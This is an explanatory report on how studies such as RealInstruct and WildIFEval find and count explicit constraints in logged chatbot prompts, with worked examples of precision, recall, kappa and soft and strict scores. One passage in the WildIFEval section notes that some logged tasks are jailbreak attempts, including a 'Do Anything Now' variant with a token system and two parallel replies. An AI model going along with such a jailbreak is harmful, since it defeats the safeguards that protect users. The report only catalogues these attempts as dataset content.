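# Detecting and Counting Explicit Constraints in Logged User Prompts

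## What counts as a constraint and what it means to count one

People often attach conditions to their chatbot requests, such as a word limit, a tone or a subject to leave out. Researchers call these conditions constraints. Since 2024, several groups have searched logged conversations for constraints to learn how common they are and to build tests of whether language models follow them. The counts depend on how each group defined a constraint and which conversations it searched.

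*WILDIFEVAL* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025), which presents a large collection of real user requests, gives this complete message as its opening example: "write a 100 words summary explaining computer science, considering high school student". The task, meaning the main thing the user wants done, is a summary that explains computer science. The paper lists two constraints on the summary, that it should be 100 words long and that it should suit high school students. Many prompts also contain context, which is background or pasted text that the user supplies for the task. This prompt has none, but if the user had pasted in a textbook chapter and asked for a summary of it, the chapter would be context.

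The three-way split comes from Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), who built RealInstruct, an earlier test set of real requests. Their paper, *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, defines a constraint as any condition, limitation or requirement that shapes the output, and gives examples covering content ("focus on the main contributions"), length and style. An explicit constraint is one that the user states, beyond naming the task itself. The student's summary should presumably also be accurate and in English, but the user did not say so, so these expectations are not counted as explicit constraints. Even in this twelve-word request, the line between task and constraint is unclear, because someone could read "summary" as a condition on the form of an explanation and count three constraints.

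*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of constraint following. It has 541 prompts built around "verifiable instructions", each of which a simple, deterministic program can check for compliance. A word count or a ban on commas qualifies, but a requirement that the text suit high school students does not. Zhou and colleagues drew up 25 types of instruction, appended one to three at random to base prompts, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and edited the results by hand. They chose types they thought were either easy to check or common in practice, rather than starting from real users' prompts, and did not count how often users ask for them. Ferraz and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the constraints in RealInstruct matched any of the 25 types, and that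 11 types never appeared. RealInstruct leaves out requests about code, where demands for a particular data format are probably more common, so the overlap across all traffic may be higher. IFEval is still in use, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports scores on it alongside IFBench, a newer set with 58 program-checked types. To find out which constraints people ask for, researchers need records of what people typed, not just a longer list of types.

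### The public logs

Companies that run chatbots hold most records of user prompts and seldom release them, so much of the public research relies on three collections. In this report, a "logged prompt" is a message that a real user sent to a chatbot and that is preserved in a dataset.

*WildChat* (2024) describes how researchers gave free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them collect the transcripts. According to Ai2, the research institute behind it, the team put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations. One ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and neither required an account. The first release holds about 1 million conversations, with more than 2.5 million turns, from April 2023 to the spring of 2024.

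A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to the end of July 2025. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that the standard version contains 3,199,860 conversations rather than 4.8 million, because it omits 1.54 million toxic ones that the full version keeps. Removing duplicates from the standard version leaves 2,869,082. These conversations aren't typical chats either. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that the log is heavy with "power" users and templated requests that look program-generated.

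*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the second log, which comes from a free website the team ran from April to August 2023. The site offered a demonstration of Vicuna, an open model, and Chatbot Arena, where visitors put the same question to two models and compare the answers. Visitors did not register, but they had to accept terms of use that allowed the release of their conversations. The dataset contains one million conversations with 25 models, in more than 150 languages and from about 210,000 internet addresses. Nearly half are with Vicuna-13B, which matters little for a study of prompts alone. The setting may matter more, because people testing a model have more reason to add conditions than people who need a summary, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes these conversations as evaluation sessions in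 which users probe and compare models.

ShareGPT was a website and browser extension through which ChatGPT users could publish conversations, and copies of several sizes circulate. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) uses two versions, labelled 52K and 92K, downloaded two months apart. The version used to train Vicuna had 125,000 conversations after cleaning, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). A percentage of ShareGPT prompts is therefore well defined only if the researcher names the copy. Users also chose which conversations to post. *ShareChat* (2025), a newer collection of publicly shared chats from five platforms, lists this self-selection as its first limitation, since people probably share the exchanges they consider appropriate or valuable.

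RealInstruct, which draws on a copy of ShareGPT, and WildIFEval, which draws on LMSYS-Chat-1M, both keep only the first message of each conversation. This makes the data easier to handle, but a user who asks for an essay and then writes "shorter, and drop the jargon" contributes a prompt without constraints.

### Detecting, decomposing and judging

Work on a log involves three tasks that produce different numbers and fail in different ways. Papers tend not to separate them, because one pipeline performs them in sequence, often with similar models.

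Detection means deciding whether a prompt contains any constraint. It gives the prevalence of constraints, which is the share of prompts in a stated population that contain at least one. Ferraz and colleagues estimate that 30% of real requests contain a constraint, but they had already removed requests that were about code or not in English.

Decomposition means rewriting a prompt as a list of separate items that someone can check one at a time, which gives the number of constraints per prompt. The human-checked part of RealInstruct has 1,055 constraints in 302 prompts, an average of about 3.5, and WildIFEval averages 3.25. Both sets contain only prompts that had already passed detection, so neither average describes logged prompts in general. WildIFEval also keeps only the tenth of prompts that its classifier labeled with the most confidence, so its 7,523 requests do not show how common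 constrained prompts are.

The number of constraints per prompt also depends on how the decomposer splits the prompt. Lior and colleagues used GPT-4o for the splitting and gave it a handful of worked examples adopted from Ferraz and colleagues. In one, a user wants a blog post that answers eleven questions about toasters, and the example answer lists eight constraints, combining, for instance, how long a toaster lasts and how often to replace it. In another, the user asks for a five-page essay and later for around 2,000 words, and the example answer combines the two demands into one constraint. These choices are sensible, but it would be just as sensible to list eleven questions and two length limits, which would give a higher average for the same text.

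Judging means deciding whether a given answer met a given constraint, and it yields a success rate. When the items take the form of yes/no questions, the list is a checklist. Lior and colleagues compute two scores from it. For an answer to a prompt with $N$ constraints, let $J_j$ be 1 if the judge finds constraint $j$ satisfied and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{soft} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} J_j \qquad\qquad \text{strict} = \prod_{j=1}^{N} J_j$$

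The soft score is the fraction of constraints the answer meets, and the strict score is 1 only if it meets them all. In the computer science example, the judge, a language model, marked the length constraint as unmet and the audience constraint as met, so the soft score is 0.5 and the strict score is 0.

The share of constraints a model satisfies can be much higher than the share of prompts it satisfies in full. On RealInstruct, GPT-4 satisfied 91.9% of the individual constraints but met every constraint in only 78.8% of the prompts. Without the denominators, readers could form quite different impressions of the same answers depending on which figure they saw.

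How the decomposer splits a prompt also affects the soft score. Suppose it had split "suitable for high school students" into plain vocabulary and no assumed knowledge, and the answer met both. The answer would then meet two constraints out of three, and its soft score would rise from 0.5 to 0.67 even though the answer is the same. The strict score would stay at 0. If the finer constraints together mean the same as the original one and the judge is consistent, splitting does not change the strict score, but overlooking or inventing a constraint can.

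Small changes in wording can also change the result. In Lior and colleagues' figure, the length constraint is "100 words" in the list of constraints but "around 100 words" in the version given to the judge. An answer of 108 words would fail the first and pass the second. Checks done by a program can also go wrong. Zhou and colleagues describe an instruction to end an email with a set phrase. If a model puts the phrase in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type can make a simple text match fail. They therefore report a second, "loose" score, which also accepts an answer if it passes after the program strips the formatting or drops the first or last line. The loose score raised the share of IFEval prompts that GPT-4 followed in full from 76.9% to 79.3%.

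IFEval involves only this last step. It adds the constraints to its prompts, so it is already known which prompts have constraints and how many. With a log, someone has to find and count the constraints first.

### Measuring errors and agreement

Two measures describe how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged items that are right. Recall is the share of true items that the detector flagged. Take 1,000 logged prompts, of which 200 really contain a constraint, and a classifier that flags 250, of which 150 are among the 200. Its precision is 150/250, or 60%, and its recall is 150/200, or 75%. Anyone who reported the flagged share as the prevalence would say 25% when the truth is 20%. The three quantities are linked:

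$$\text{true prevalence} = \text{flagged share} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Here that is 0.25 × 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.20. The correction needs both precision and recall, and recall is harder to get. A team that rereads only the flagged prompts can estimate precision, but it can't tell how many constraints the classifier missed. To estimate recall, it also has to read a sample of the rejected prompts.

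All of this assumes that somebody knows which prompts "really" contain a constraint. In practice the truth is what human annotators say, and annotators differ. The obvious measure is the percentage of prompts on which two of them give the same label, but two people who labelled at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

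A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, each read the same 100 prompts and mark whether they contain a constraint:

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Ana: no | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 25 + 55 = 80 prompts, so observed agreement is 0.80. Ana says yes 40% of the time and Ben 30%. If their labels were independent, both would say yes on 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of prompts and both would say no on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%, so chance agreement is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.57, which means their agreement is a little over halfway from chance to perfect.

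The correction matters most when one label is rare. In Artstein's example, annotators search a text for passages about gene renaming, which make up roughly 200 of its 19,000 words. Two annotators who each marked 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on about 98% of the text, but their kappa would be close to zero.

Artstein and Poesio survey kappa and related agreement coefficients in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Studies of constraints also report Krippendorff's alpha, which handles more than two annotators. For example, Ferraz and colleagues use alpha to measure agreement among three human annotators and kappa to measure agreement between a model and the human majority.

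A single coefficient can still hide which category annotators disagree on more. The manual of GATE, a toolkit for annotating text, recommends looking at agreement category by category. Ana and Ben's agreement on "yes" is twice the number of prompts they both marked "yes", divided by the total number of yeses they gave, which is 50/70, or 71%. The same calculation for "no" gives 110/130, or 85%, so they agree more on which prompts have no constraint than on which have one.

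High agreement does not make the labels right, either. If both annotators follow written guidelines that count every question in the toaster prompt as a constraint, they will agree, but a reader who sees those questions as the task will think both are wrong.

Kappa fits detection and judging well because in both tasks the annotators give a yes or no to the same fixed items. It is harder to apply to decomposition. If one annotator splits the toaster prompt into eight items and another into eleven, someone must decide which items correspond before calculating kappa.

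## RealInstruct: a yes/no classifier checked by its authors

Ferraz and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, built RealInstruct to test whether language models follow the constraints that real users set. They argued that invented constraints are sometimes artificially difficult, and that models could improve on tests full of them without getting better at real requests. To build the test set, they had to find logged prompts with constraints, and the estimate that 30% of real requests contain a constraint comes from that search. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025), in an overview of such tests, lists RealInstruct as the work that introduced real user queries as a source of test cases.

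Besides containing a constraint, a good test prompt has to make sense on its own, contain no personal information and be reasonably harmless. The team rejected prompts that failed any of these requirements, and counted some of them under the same "no" as prompts without constraints, which makes the percentages harder to interpret.

### Six filtering steps

The team started from a public copy of ShareGPT on Hugging Face. They deleted the chatbot's replies and dropped conversations that were not in English. They then had Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, a small open model from 2023, decide whether each conversation included a request about code, and discarded those that did. From the rest they kept only the user's first message. The same model then picked out the first messages that contained constraints, and the team read some of the messages it picked.

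That is the order in the paper's appendix. The main text lists five steps, begins with the cut to the first message, and calls the code filter "zero-shot", meaning the model got instructions but no worked examples. But the prompt in the appendix includes two worked examples.

The order affects which prompts remain. In the appendix version, Mistral checked all of the user's messages in a conversation for code. A conversation that began with a request for a cover letter and later turned to a spreadsheet macro would presumably have been removed entirely. If the main text has the order right, the cover letter request would have stayed in. The paper does not give the number of prompts left after each step, so it's hard to tell how much the order matters.

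### The classifier prompt

In the prompt for the constraint filter, the team gave Mistral a short explanation and five worked examples, then asked for a "Yes" or "No" classification. The explanation describes constraints as more detailed rules, conditions or guidelines that shape the output. It also gives six cue phrases. Three begin with "make sure to", and the others are "write as if you were", "write in the format of" and "avoid mentioning".

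All six cue phrases are commands, and none involves a number. People often put a constraint in the middle of a request, as in the "100 words summary" from WildIFEval, and the cue phrases would not help Mistral recognise it. The worked examples partly make up for this.

| Request in the worked example | Conditions a reader might find in it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| List top websites and compare them with a given one | In table format | Yes |
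| Help write a Dungeons & Dragons adventure | Five players, a named setting, questions before any answer | No |
| Make money from a starting sum of $100 | As quickly as possible, with good returns | No |
| Write headlines for a vacation rental website | Four to six words, half of them alliterative, a verb in each, no repeated words, a table of five cities | Yes |
| Pitch a viral social app | Inspired by *The Hunger Games*, with "a fun twist" | Yes |

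The prompt includes no reasons for these answers. The Dungeons & Dragons request has at least three conditions but still gets a "No", probably because the user insists on questions first. Ferraz and colleagues told Mistral to answer "No" to any request that concerns code or is not self-contained, meaning that the assistant would need more context or would have to ask something before it could start. So a "No" can mean that the prompt has no constraint, that it concerns code or that it can't stand alone, and the model's output doesn't show which.

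The team may have answered "No" to the $100 request for the same reason, since a sensible adviser would want to know more about the user. Or they may have felt that speed and good returns are properties of the investment, not of the text the model writes. Either explanation is defensible, but Mistral received only the "No", without a reason.

The app pitch is the most debatable of the five examples. The social app is clearly the task, and the *Hunger Games* theme could be part of it too. That would leave only "give it a fun twist!" as a possible constraint, and almost any pitch would satisfy that wish about tone. It could count because the user stated it explicitly and it goes beyond naming the task. But the user with $100 also explicitly stated a wish, and a more definite one. Together, the two examples suggest that a vague remark about the style of the output counts as a constraint, while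 a firm condition on the substance of the advice doesn't.

I suspect that light remarks of this kind ("make it fun", "keep it simple") are common in chat logs. If so, the label on this one example could noticeably change the flagged share. Ferraz and colleagues do not report running the classifier without the example. Lior and colleagues reused the whole prompt word for word in WildIFEval, including this example, with a different model and a stricter cut-off.

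### 44%, 30% and possibly 13%

Mistral answered "Yes" to 44% of the English, non-code requests. The authors then acted as auditors, each marking every prompt in a set as "Relevant" or "Not relevant". A different author reread the prompts marked "Relevant", and the team kept only those that both had marked that way. They report that 30% of the data they reviewed "contained constraints according to the auditors".

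It is unclear what this 30% is a share of. In the paper's introduction, the authors estimate that 30% of real users' requests to language models require satisfying some constraints. If so, Mistral's figure of 44% of eligible requests was too high, and the auditors' 30% corrects it. The appendix gives the two percentages in consecutive sentences, as though they measured the same thing. But for the 30% to describe all eligible requests, the auditors must have either read a sample that included prompts Mistral had rejected, or read only flagged prompts and multiplied the share that held up by 44%. In the second case, about 68% of the flagged prompts must have held up (0.30 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68). The paper mentions neither procedure.

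What it does describe points to a lower figure. According to the appendix, the team used the model to retrieve examples and passed a subset of these on for review. The auditors' guideline defines the job as "reviewing the instructions that the language model marked as containing constraints". If the auditors saw only flagged prompts and 30% of those contained a constraint, then 30% is the precision of the classifier. The share of all eligible requests would be

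$$0.44 \times 0.30 = 0.132$$

or about 13%, plus the prompts with constraints that Mistral missed. Mistral would have to have missed more than half of all constrained prompts for the true share to get back up to 30%.

The number of constraints extracted from RealInstruct's validation set also fits badly with the 13%. This set has 842 prompts, separate from the 302 in the human-checked test set, and according to the paper no human validated it. If these are typical flagged prompts and only 30% of flagged prompts contain a constraint, then about 250 of the 842 do. Yet GPT-4, which the team used for decomposition, extracted 2,500 constraints from the set. That would be about ten for each of the 250 prompts, whereas prompts in the test set average 3.5.

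Two things could explain this. GPT-4 may have produced constraints for prompts that have none, because the team's prompt told it that the instruction contains constraints and all five worked examples list at least two. The main text can also be read to mean that all 1,144 prompts passed the relevance check and that the 842 skipped only the later check of their decompositions. Still, the number makes me somewhat less confident that the classifier was wrong about seven flagged prompts in ten.

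The auditors' label also mixes several questions, as Mistral's "No" did. The guideline tells auditors to mark a prompt "Not relevant" if it has no constraint, is not in English, concerns code, is not self-contained, includes personal information, or makes a harmful or biased request. A request for a 200-word racist joke has an obvious constraint, but an auditor should have marked it "Not relevant". If the 30% is the share marked "Relevant", it understates how many of the reviewed prompts contained a constraint. The words "contained constraints" suggest a separate count, but the guideline doesn't ask for one. Harmful requests probably account for few of the rejections, since the authors write elsewhere that they removed only flagrant cases. Prompts that depend on something outside the message could account for many more.

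The double check also covered only the prompts marked "Relevant". An author who reread them could remove some but couldn't restore any that a colleague had wrongly rejected, which pushes the share down. Because nobody reread the rejected prompts, an agreement figure such as kappa can't be calculated for this step. The agreement figures in the paper are for judgments of whether an answer satisfies a constraint.

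Outsiders could test the 44% by rerunning the classifier, because the copy of ShareGPT is public, the prompt is printed in full and anyone can download Mistral. The auditors' verdicts are harder to check, because RealInstruct had not been released when Lior and colleagues wrote their paper. Readers could work out which percentage applies if the authors stated how many prompts the auditors read and whether Mistral had flagged all of them.

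I think the text better supports the lower reading, because the guideline describes the procedure and the introduction only summarises the result. But the higher reading could still be right, since the authors know what they did and may have described their sample carelessly, as they seem to have done with the number of filtering steps. I would not cite the 30% without mentioning the 13%.

### Task, context and constraints

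The team prompted a March 2023 version of GPT-4 to decompose each request into a task, a context and a numbered list of constraints. They had also tried splitting requests into just a task and constraints, but found that GPT-4 was more accurate with three parts. They give no numbers for this comparison and explain it only by saying that the separation makes the job simpler.

Pasted text may be why GPT-4 separates context from the task and the constraints. In one worked example, a user pastes an email to a client who hasn't replied and asks for a follow-up that is as brief as possible and has "high complexity and burstiness". The old email goes under context, and the two demands become constraints. Without a context part, GPT-4 would have to put the email in the task or the constraints, and it could easily mistake a line such as "Hoping for your earliest reply" for a demand. The team merged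 task and context again once GPT-4 had finished, so the separate context part was useful only during the split.

In the other four worked examples the context is empty, even when the prompt includes an obvious candidate. In one, a user who wants an essay about travel to Taiwan supplies notes from a trip, including a meal of fried stinky tofu and a stone in a Taipei museum that looks like meat. These notes seem to fit the paper's definition of context, which covers facts and circumstances that help the model, but the example lists them as two constraints on what the essay should describe.

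The finished dataset has similar cases. In one, a user describes a project and asks for an executive summary of a research grant proposal. The decomposition lists three constraints, all facts about the project: it lasts 12 months, it involves three part-time researchers, and they will interview marketing managers at large companies. The summary should mention these facts, but the user never phrased them as demands.

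RealInstruct also handles roles inconsistently. One sample lists the instruction to act as a creative director as a constraint, while another keeps "You are Artu, the world's most prominent SciFi writer" in the task.

The authors checked the decompositions of the 302 test prompts by hand. They all annotated a first batch of 15, discussed their disagreements and kept the best versions as a standard. Under their guideline, they looked for constraints that GPT-4 had missed, invented or repeated, and split items that combined unrelated demands. Each constraint had to make sense without the others, so that a judge could check it alone. They were supposed to change GPT-4's version only if a mistake would affect the judging of answers, but they still corrected or rewrote 42.4% of the decompositions, or about 128 of the 302.

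That is a high rate for a step that later projects often leave to a model alone, although newer models may well do better than GPT-4 did in 2023. The paper does not break the corrections down by type, so their effect on the counts is hard to judge. Missed constraints make the average too low and invented ones make it too high, while vaguely worded ones don't change it.

The unreviewed validation set averages 3.0 constraints per prompt, compared with 3.5 in the reviewed set. This weakly suggests that the auditors mostly added or split constraints, but the two sets may also contain different kinds of prompts. If GPT-4 made mistakes at the same rate in both, around 350 of the 842 unreviewed decompositions still need correction.

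The request for a blog post about toasters has eight constraints in the paper's worked example but ten in its samples from the finished dataset. The longer list separates how long a toaster lasts from how often to replace it, and electricity use from wattage, but still combines the two questions about where Mueller makes its appliances. The paper doesn't mention whether an auditor made the change or GPT-4 departed from the worked example.

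### What users asked for

Ferraz and colleagues manually sorted the 1,055 constraints in the reviewed set into 22 groups, including "Others". The nine largest groups are listed below.

| Group | Share of constraints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Others | 28.8% | Divide a story into parts to keep up the suspense |
| Include something | 26.4% | Cover water safety |
| Demands on each item | 6.4% | Recommend three dishes for every restaurant |
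| Tone or writing style | 5.9% | Write like Taylor Swift |
| Negation | 5.3% | Use no hashtags |
| Include details | 4.5% | Make the explanations detailed but easy to follow |
| Formatting | 3.7% | Answer in JSON |
| Number of items | 3.2% | Produce ten slides |
| Number of words | 2.7% | Write 100 to 150 words |

The remaining 13 groups share about 13% of the constraints. Word limits, the standard example of a constraint, make up only about one in forty. "Include something" and "Others" together contain more than half of all constraints, and the authors acknowledge that the size of "Others" leaves room for a better classification. "Include something" is the group that depends most on how the team decomposed prompts. If the team had treated the toaster questions and the grant details as part of the task rather than as constraints, this group would be much smaller and the average number of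 constraints per prompt would be lower.

Test sets by paid writers tend to contain more constraints. In the paper's comparison, InFoBench, which has 500 instructions from crowdworkers, averages 4.5 constraints per instruction, and FollowBench, which is partly synthetic, averages 5. RealInstruct averages fewer, even though the team selected its prompts for having constraints. Some of the gap may come from different ways of splitting instructions into constraints.

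*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), which builds a test in IFEval's style, reports that 56.4% of the original IFEval prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three.

IFEval's 25 constraint types also differ in kind, which makes the 6.3% overlap with RealInstruct less surprising. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* reuses some of them, including wrapping the whole answer in quotation marks, ending it in a fixed way and writing it entirely in capitals. A program can check these easily, but I doubt many people would want them from a chatbot.

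The share of verifiable constraints in RealInstruct is probably higher than the 6.3% that match IFEval's 25 types. A simple program could check other things that these users asked for, such as whether a table has the right columns or whether every headline has four to six words. The 6.3% also depends on how strictly the authors matched constraints to types. They do not explain, for example, whether a request for "around 500 words" counts as a match for a type with an exact limit.

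## WildIFEval: the same classifier prompt with a stricter cut-off

For WildIFEval, Lior and colleagues kept RealInstruct's definition of a constraint and its classifier prompt, but searched LMSYS-Chat-1M instead of ShareGPT. They also replaced Mistral 7B with Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with more than fifty times as many parameters. They recorded the probability that Llama assigned to "yes", rather than using its answer, and kept the tenth of requests with the highest probabilities.

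### From a million conversations to 7,523 tasks

The team took the first user message of each conversation and dropped messages that were not in English, concerned code or contained toxic language, which they detected with the open-source package Detoxify. Llama then scored the remaining messages, and GPT-4o decomposed the highest-scoring tenth into constraints. Finally, the team thinned out any constraint that appeared in more than 40 tasks, so that a few common ones would not dominate the scores, and removed tasks with more than eight constraints.

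This left 7,523 tasks with 24,731 distinct constraints. The paper gives an average of 3.25 constraints per task, but the average must be at least 24,731 / 7,523, or about 3.29, because a constraint shared by several tasks counts only once among the distinct ones. The first version of the paper has the same 3.25 for a larger dataset, so the figure is probably left over from that version.

The number of tasks is also lower than expected. If 7,523 is about a tenth of the messages that Llama scored, Llama scored only about 75,000 messages, and the filters for language, code and toxicity must have removed more than nine in ten conversations, which seems like too many. The thinning may explain part of the gap. If someone had sent the same template thousands of times, thinning its constraints could have removed thousands of tasks.

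The list of domains may reflect such templates. The team had a model name the 20 domains that best cover the tasks, and it included "Chemical Industry" alongside broad fields such as education and business. Runs of near-identical requests are a likelier reason than a large number of chemists among the users. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't give the number of messages left after each step.

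According to the paper, the thinning affected 15 constraints, less than 0.15% of all distinct wordings. Each appeared in at least 41 tasks, so together they accounted for at least 615 occurrences. The rule also required an exact match, so it could miss repeats of the same demand that GPT-4o had worded differently. Because the team thinned the most repeated wordings, the dataset is a poor guide to how often users repeat a popular condition.

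### What the "yes" probability measures

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If Llama gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 for one request and 0.97 for another, a program that reads only the answer would probably record "Yes" for both. Lior and colleagues' method compares the probability with a cut-off, and a high enough cut-off keeps only the second request.

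Some details of the cut-off are available only from a machine-written summary of the version that Lior and colleagues published at ACL 2026. The summary gives a cut-off of about 0.94, a mean probability of 0.29 and a median of 0.07. If these figures are right, Llama gave "No" a very high probability for at least half of the requests.

The size of the selected group doesn't show how common constraints are, because the team fixed it in advance. The top tenth would be the same size whether 5% or 50% of the messages had constraints. At 5%, at least half of the selected messages would have none, while at 50%, the team would have discarded at least four constrained messages for every one it kept.

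The discarded probabilities are more informative. If they were well calibrated, so that "yes" was right for 70% of the requests scored 0.70, for example, their mean of 0.29 would imply that 29% of requests deserve a "Yes", close to RealInstruct's 30%. But nobody has shown that Llama's probabilities are calibrated for this prompt, and a "No" is as ambiguous here as in RealInstruct. Counting every score above 0.5 as a "Yes" would not settle the matter either. Given the mean, a median of 0.07 and a cut-off of 0.94, that count could be anything from 10% to almost 50% of requests.

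A strict cut-off also changes which constraints are included, because requests that resemble the cue phrases in the classifier prompt should get the highest probabilities. "Write a toast and make sure to avoid mentioning the divorce" would probably pass, while "A short toast for my sister's wedding", which also contains a constraint, would be excluded if it scored 0.8. The paper doesn't test for this bias, but some of its tasks contain no cue phrase, so the effect may be modest.

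Requests with many constraints probably also pass the cut-off more often, since each constraint makes the classifier more likely to answer "Yes". WildIFEval's average number of constraints would then be higher than the average for constrained requests in general.

One task in the appendix suggests that many conditions together can even override the rest of the classifier prompt. The task is a template for answering questions about a PDF, and GPT-4o found eight constraints in it. It refers to search results that aren't there and has an unfilled placeholder where the user's question should be. The classifier should have answered "No" because of the missing context, but the task scored in the top tenth.

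### The cap of eight

Removing tasks with more than eight constraints lowers the average. Lior and colleagues describe such tasks as rare but do not report how many there were. If they had removed 150 tasks with 11 constraints each, including those tasks would raise the average from 3.29 to about 3.44.

Whether a task exceeds the cap depends on how GPT-4o splits it. In another example from the appendix, a student wants a study plan for four semesters. GPT-4o listed eight constraints, the last of which covers the availability of four courses. If it had listed each course separately, the task would have had 11 constraints and been removed from the dataset. The PDF template was even closer to removal. GPT-4o combined "short and concise" with the demand for a step-by-step answer, and splitting them would have produced a ninth constraint.

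The cap makes the average less sensitive to finer splitting. A decomposer that splits more finely lengthens most lists, but it also pushes the longest ones over the cap, which excludes them from the average.

Lior and colleagues note that some of the tasks with many constraints are attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or trick it into giving answers it is supposed to refuse. One is a version of the well-known "Do Anything Now" prompt, with five constraints that include a token system and two parallel replies. Users stated these constraints, so they belong in a count of explicit constraints, but they are less useful as evidence of what people want from an essay or an email.

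### Eight types, one label each

Earlier work used either very broad categories, such as "content", or very narrow ones, such as rules about parts of speech. Lior and colleagues defined eight types by looking at the most frequent words in their constraints and drawing on the older schemes. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, then assigned each constraint to one type.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
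| Include / Avoid | Things the answer must contain or leave out | Do not add new information |
| Focus / Emphasis | Topics that should get priority | The events should take place in 1998 |
| Style and Tone | Formality, mood, imitation of an author | Use a casual and polite tone |
| Format and Structure | Tables, lists, layout | Organise the steps in a markdown table |
| Length | Limits on words, characters or sentences | Answer in two words |
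| Persona and Role | A character or point of view | You are 21 years old |
| Ensure Quality | Accuracy, coherence, clarity | Give the poem a strong rhythm |
| Editing | How to change a text the user supplied | Keep all facts in the original sentence |

The two most common types are Include / Avoid and Focus / Emphasis, and the rarest is Editing. Similarly, the largest named group in RealInstruct is "Include something".

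WildIFEval allowed only one type per constraint and described constraints that fit several types as relatively rare. The labelling prompt makes that doubtful. It gives "Each sentence should be kept under 20 words" as an example of Length and "Shorten all sentences to 5 words" as an example of Editing. In the sample table in the paper's first version, a user pastes in a text and asks for the sentences to be as short as possible, and the label is Length. Other labels are odd. For example, DeepSeek-V3 put "Each semester should consist of exactly 4 courses" under Length. The prompt also allowed a ninth answer, "Other", which appears several times in the printed examples.

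Lior and colleagues also measured which types occur together, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a \text{ and } b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

$P(a)$ is the share of tasks with at least one constraint of type $a$. A value above 0 means two types occur together in a task more often than if they were independent. Persona and Role and Style and Tone occur together slightly more often than expected, but most pairs have values below 0.

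Much of that may be because tasks have so few constraints that including one type leaves less room for others. If every task had two constraints, drawn at random from eight equally common types, a given type would appear in 15 of 64 tasks, or 23.4%, and a given pair in 2 of 64, or 3.1%. If the types appeared independently, the pair would appear in 23.4% × 23.4%, or 5.5%, of tasks, so the PMI would be negative even though users had no preference about combinations. The differences between pairs are more informative, such as how seldom Format and Structure appears with Style and Tone.

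The wording of the constraints is similarly hard to interpret. About 65% begin with a verb, and among those "Provide" is the most common (21.1%), followed by "Do" (19.2%). WildIFEval takes this as a sign that users prefer general demands to specific ones like "Summarize". But it also acknowledges that GPT-4o chose the verbs, so users may have phrased the same demands quite differently.

### Quality and focus as content

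Focus / Emphasis is the constraint type that most readers would dispute. In one example, a user asks for a first-person story of 16,000 characters about surviving a shark attack in Florida in 1998. The paper lists five constraints and labels three of them Focus / Emphasis: the shark attack, the year and the place. But the shark attack is surely the subject of the story, and so part of the task. Someone who also counts the year and the place as part of the task is left with two constraints, the narrator and the length.

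Some prompts may have no constraints left once context is excluded. One user pastes in a paragraph about the universe becoming self-aware and asks for an essay "based on the following outline". GPT-4o turned the paragraph into six constraints, and DeepSeek-V3 labelled four of them Focus / Emphasis and two Include / Avoid. All six restate points from the outline. If the outline is context, the only remaining condition is to follow it, and it is debatable whether that is a constraint or just the task. So the disagreement affects whether a prompt counts as constrained, as well as how many constraints it has.

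The labelling prompt's examples of Ensure Quality include accuracy, coherence and covering the key details, which almost every user wants whether or not they mention them. A user who writes "make sure the answer is correct" has stated a condition, so it counts as an explicit constraint, but it hardly changes what a good answer looks like. Other constraints of this type do, such as one user's request for a poem with a strong rhythm, since a poem can be fine without one.

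Lior and colleagues acknowledge the general problem in their limitations, where they call the line between constraint and task "somewhat vague" and add that some constraints may closely reflect the task itself. Two benchmarks from late 2026 draw more of these distinctions in advance. *ComplexIF* (2026) has separate splits for format constraints and semantic instructions, and *LIFT* (2026) distinguishes style from content and counts doing the main task as part of the score. Neither approach settles whether the year of a shark attack is a constraint, but readers can at least see results for format or style separately from those for content.

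### Two versions and the missing human check

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, describes about 12,000 tasks. The second, from October 2025, has 7,523 and doesn't mention the drop.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | About 12,000 | 7,523 |
| Reported constraints per task | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Model that decomposed the tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o |
| Main score | Mean score | Strict and soft scores |
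| Section on human verification | Yes | No |

The new decomposer is the most important change for anyone who counts constraints, because GPT-4o may split requests differently from Llama 3.1 70B. The change could also have removed some tasks by pushing them over the cap, but it probably doesn't explain a loss of more than 4,000 tasks if such cases are as rare as the authors write.

Version 2 reports no human check of the filter or the decomposition in its main text or appendices. Its authors read some tasks and some failed answers themselves. They also compared candidate judges with GPT-4o on 500 tasks, but that comparison involved only models and covered only how they judge answers.

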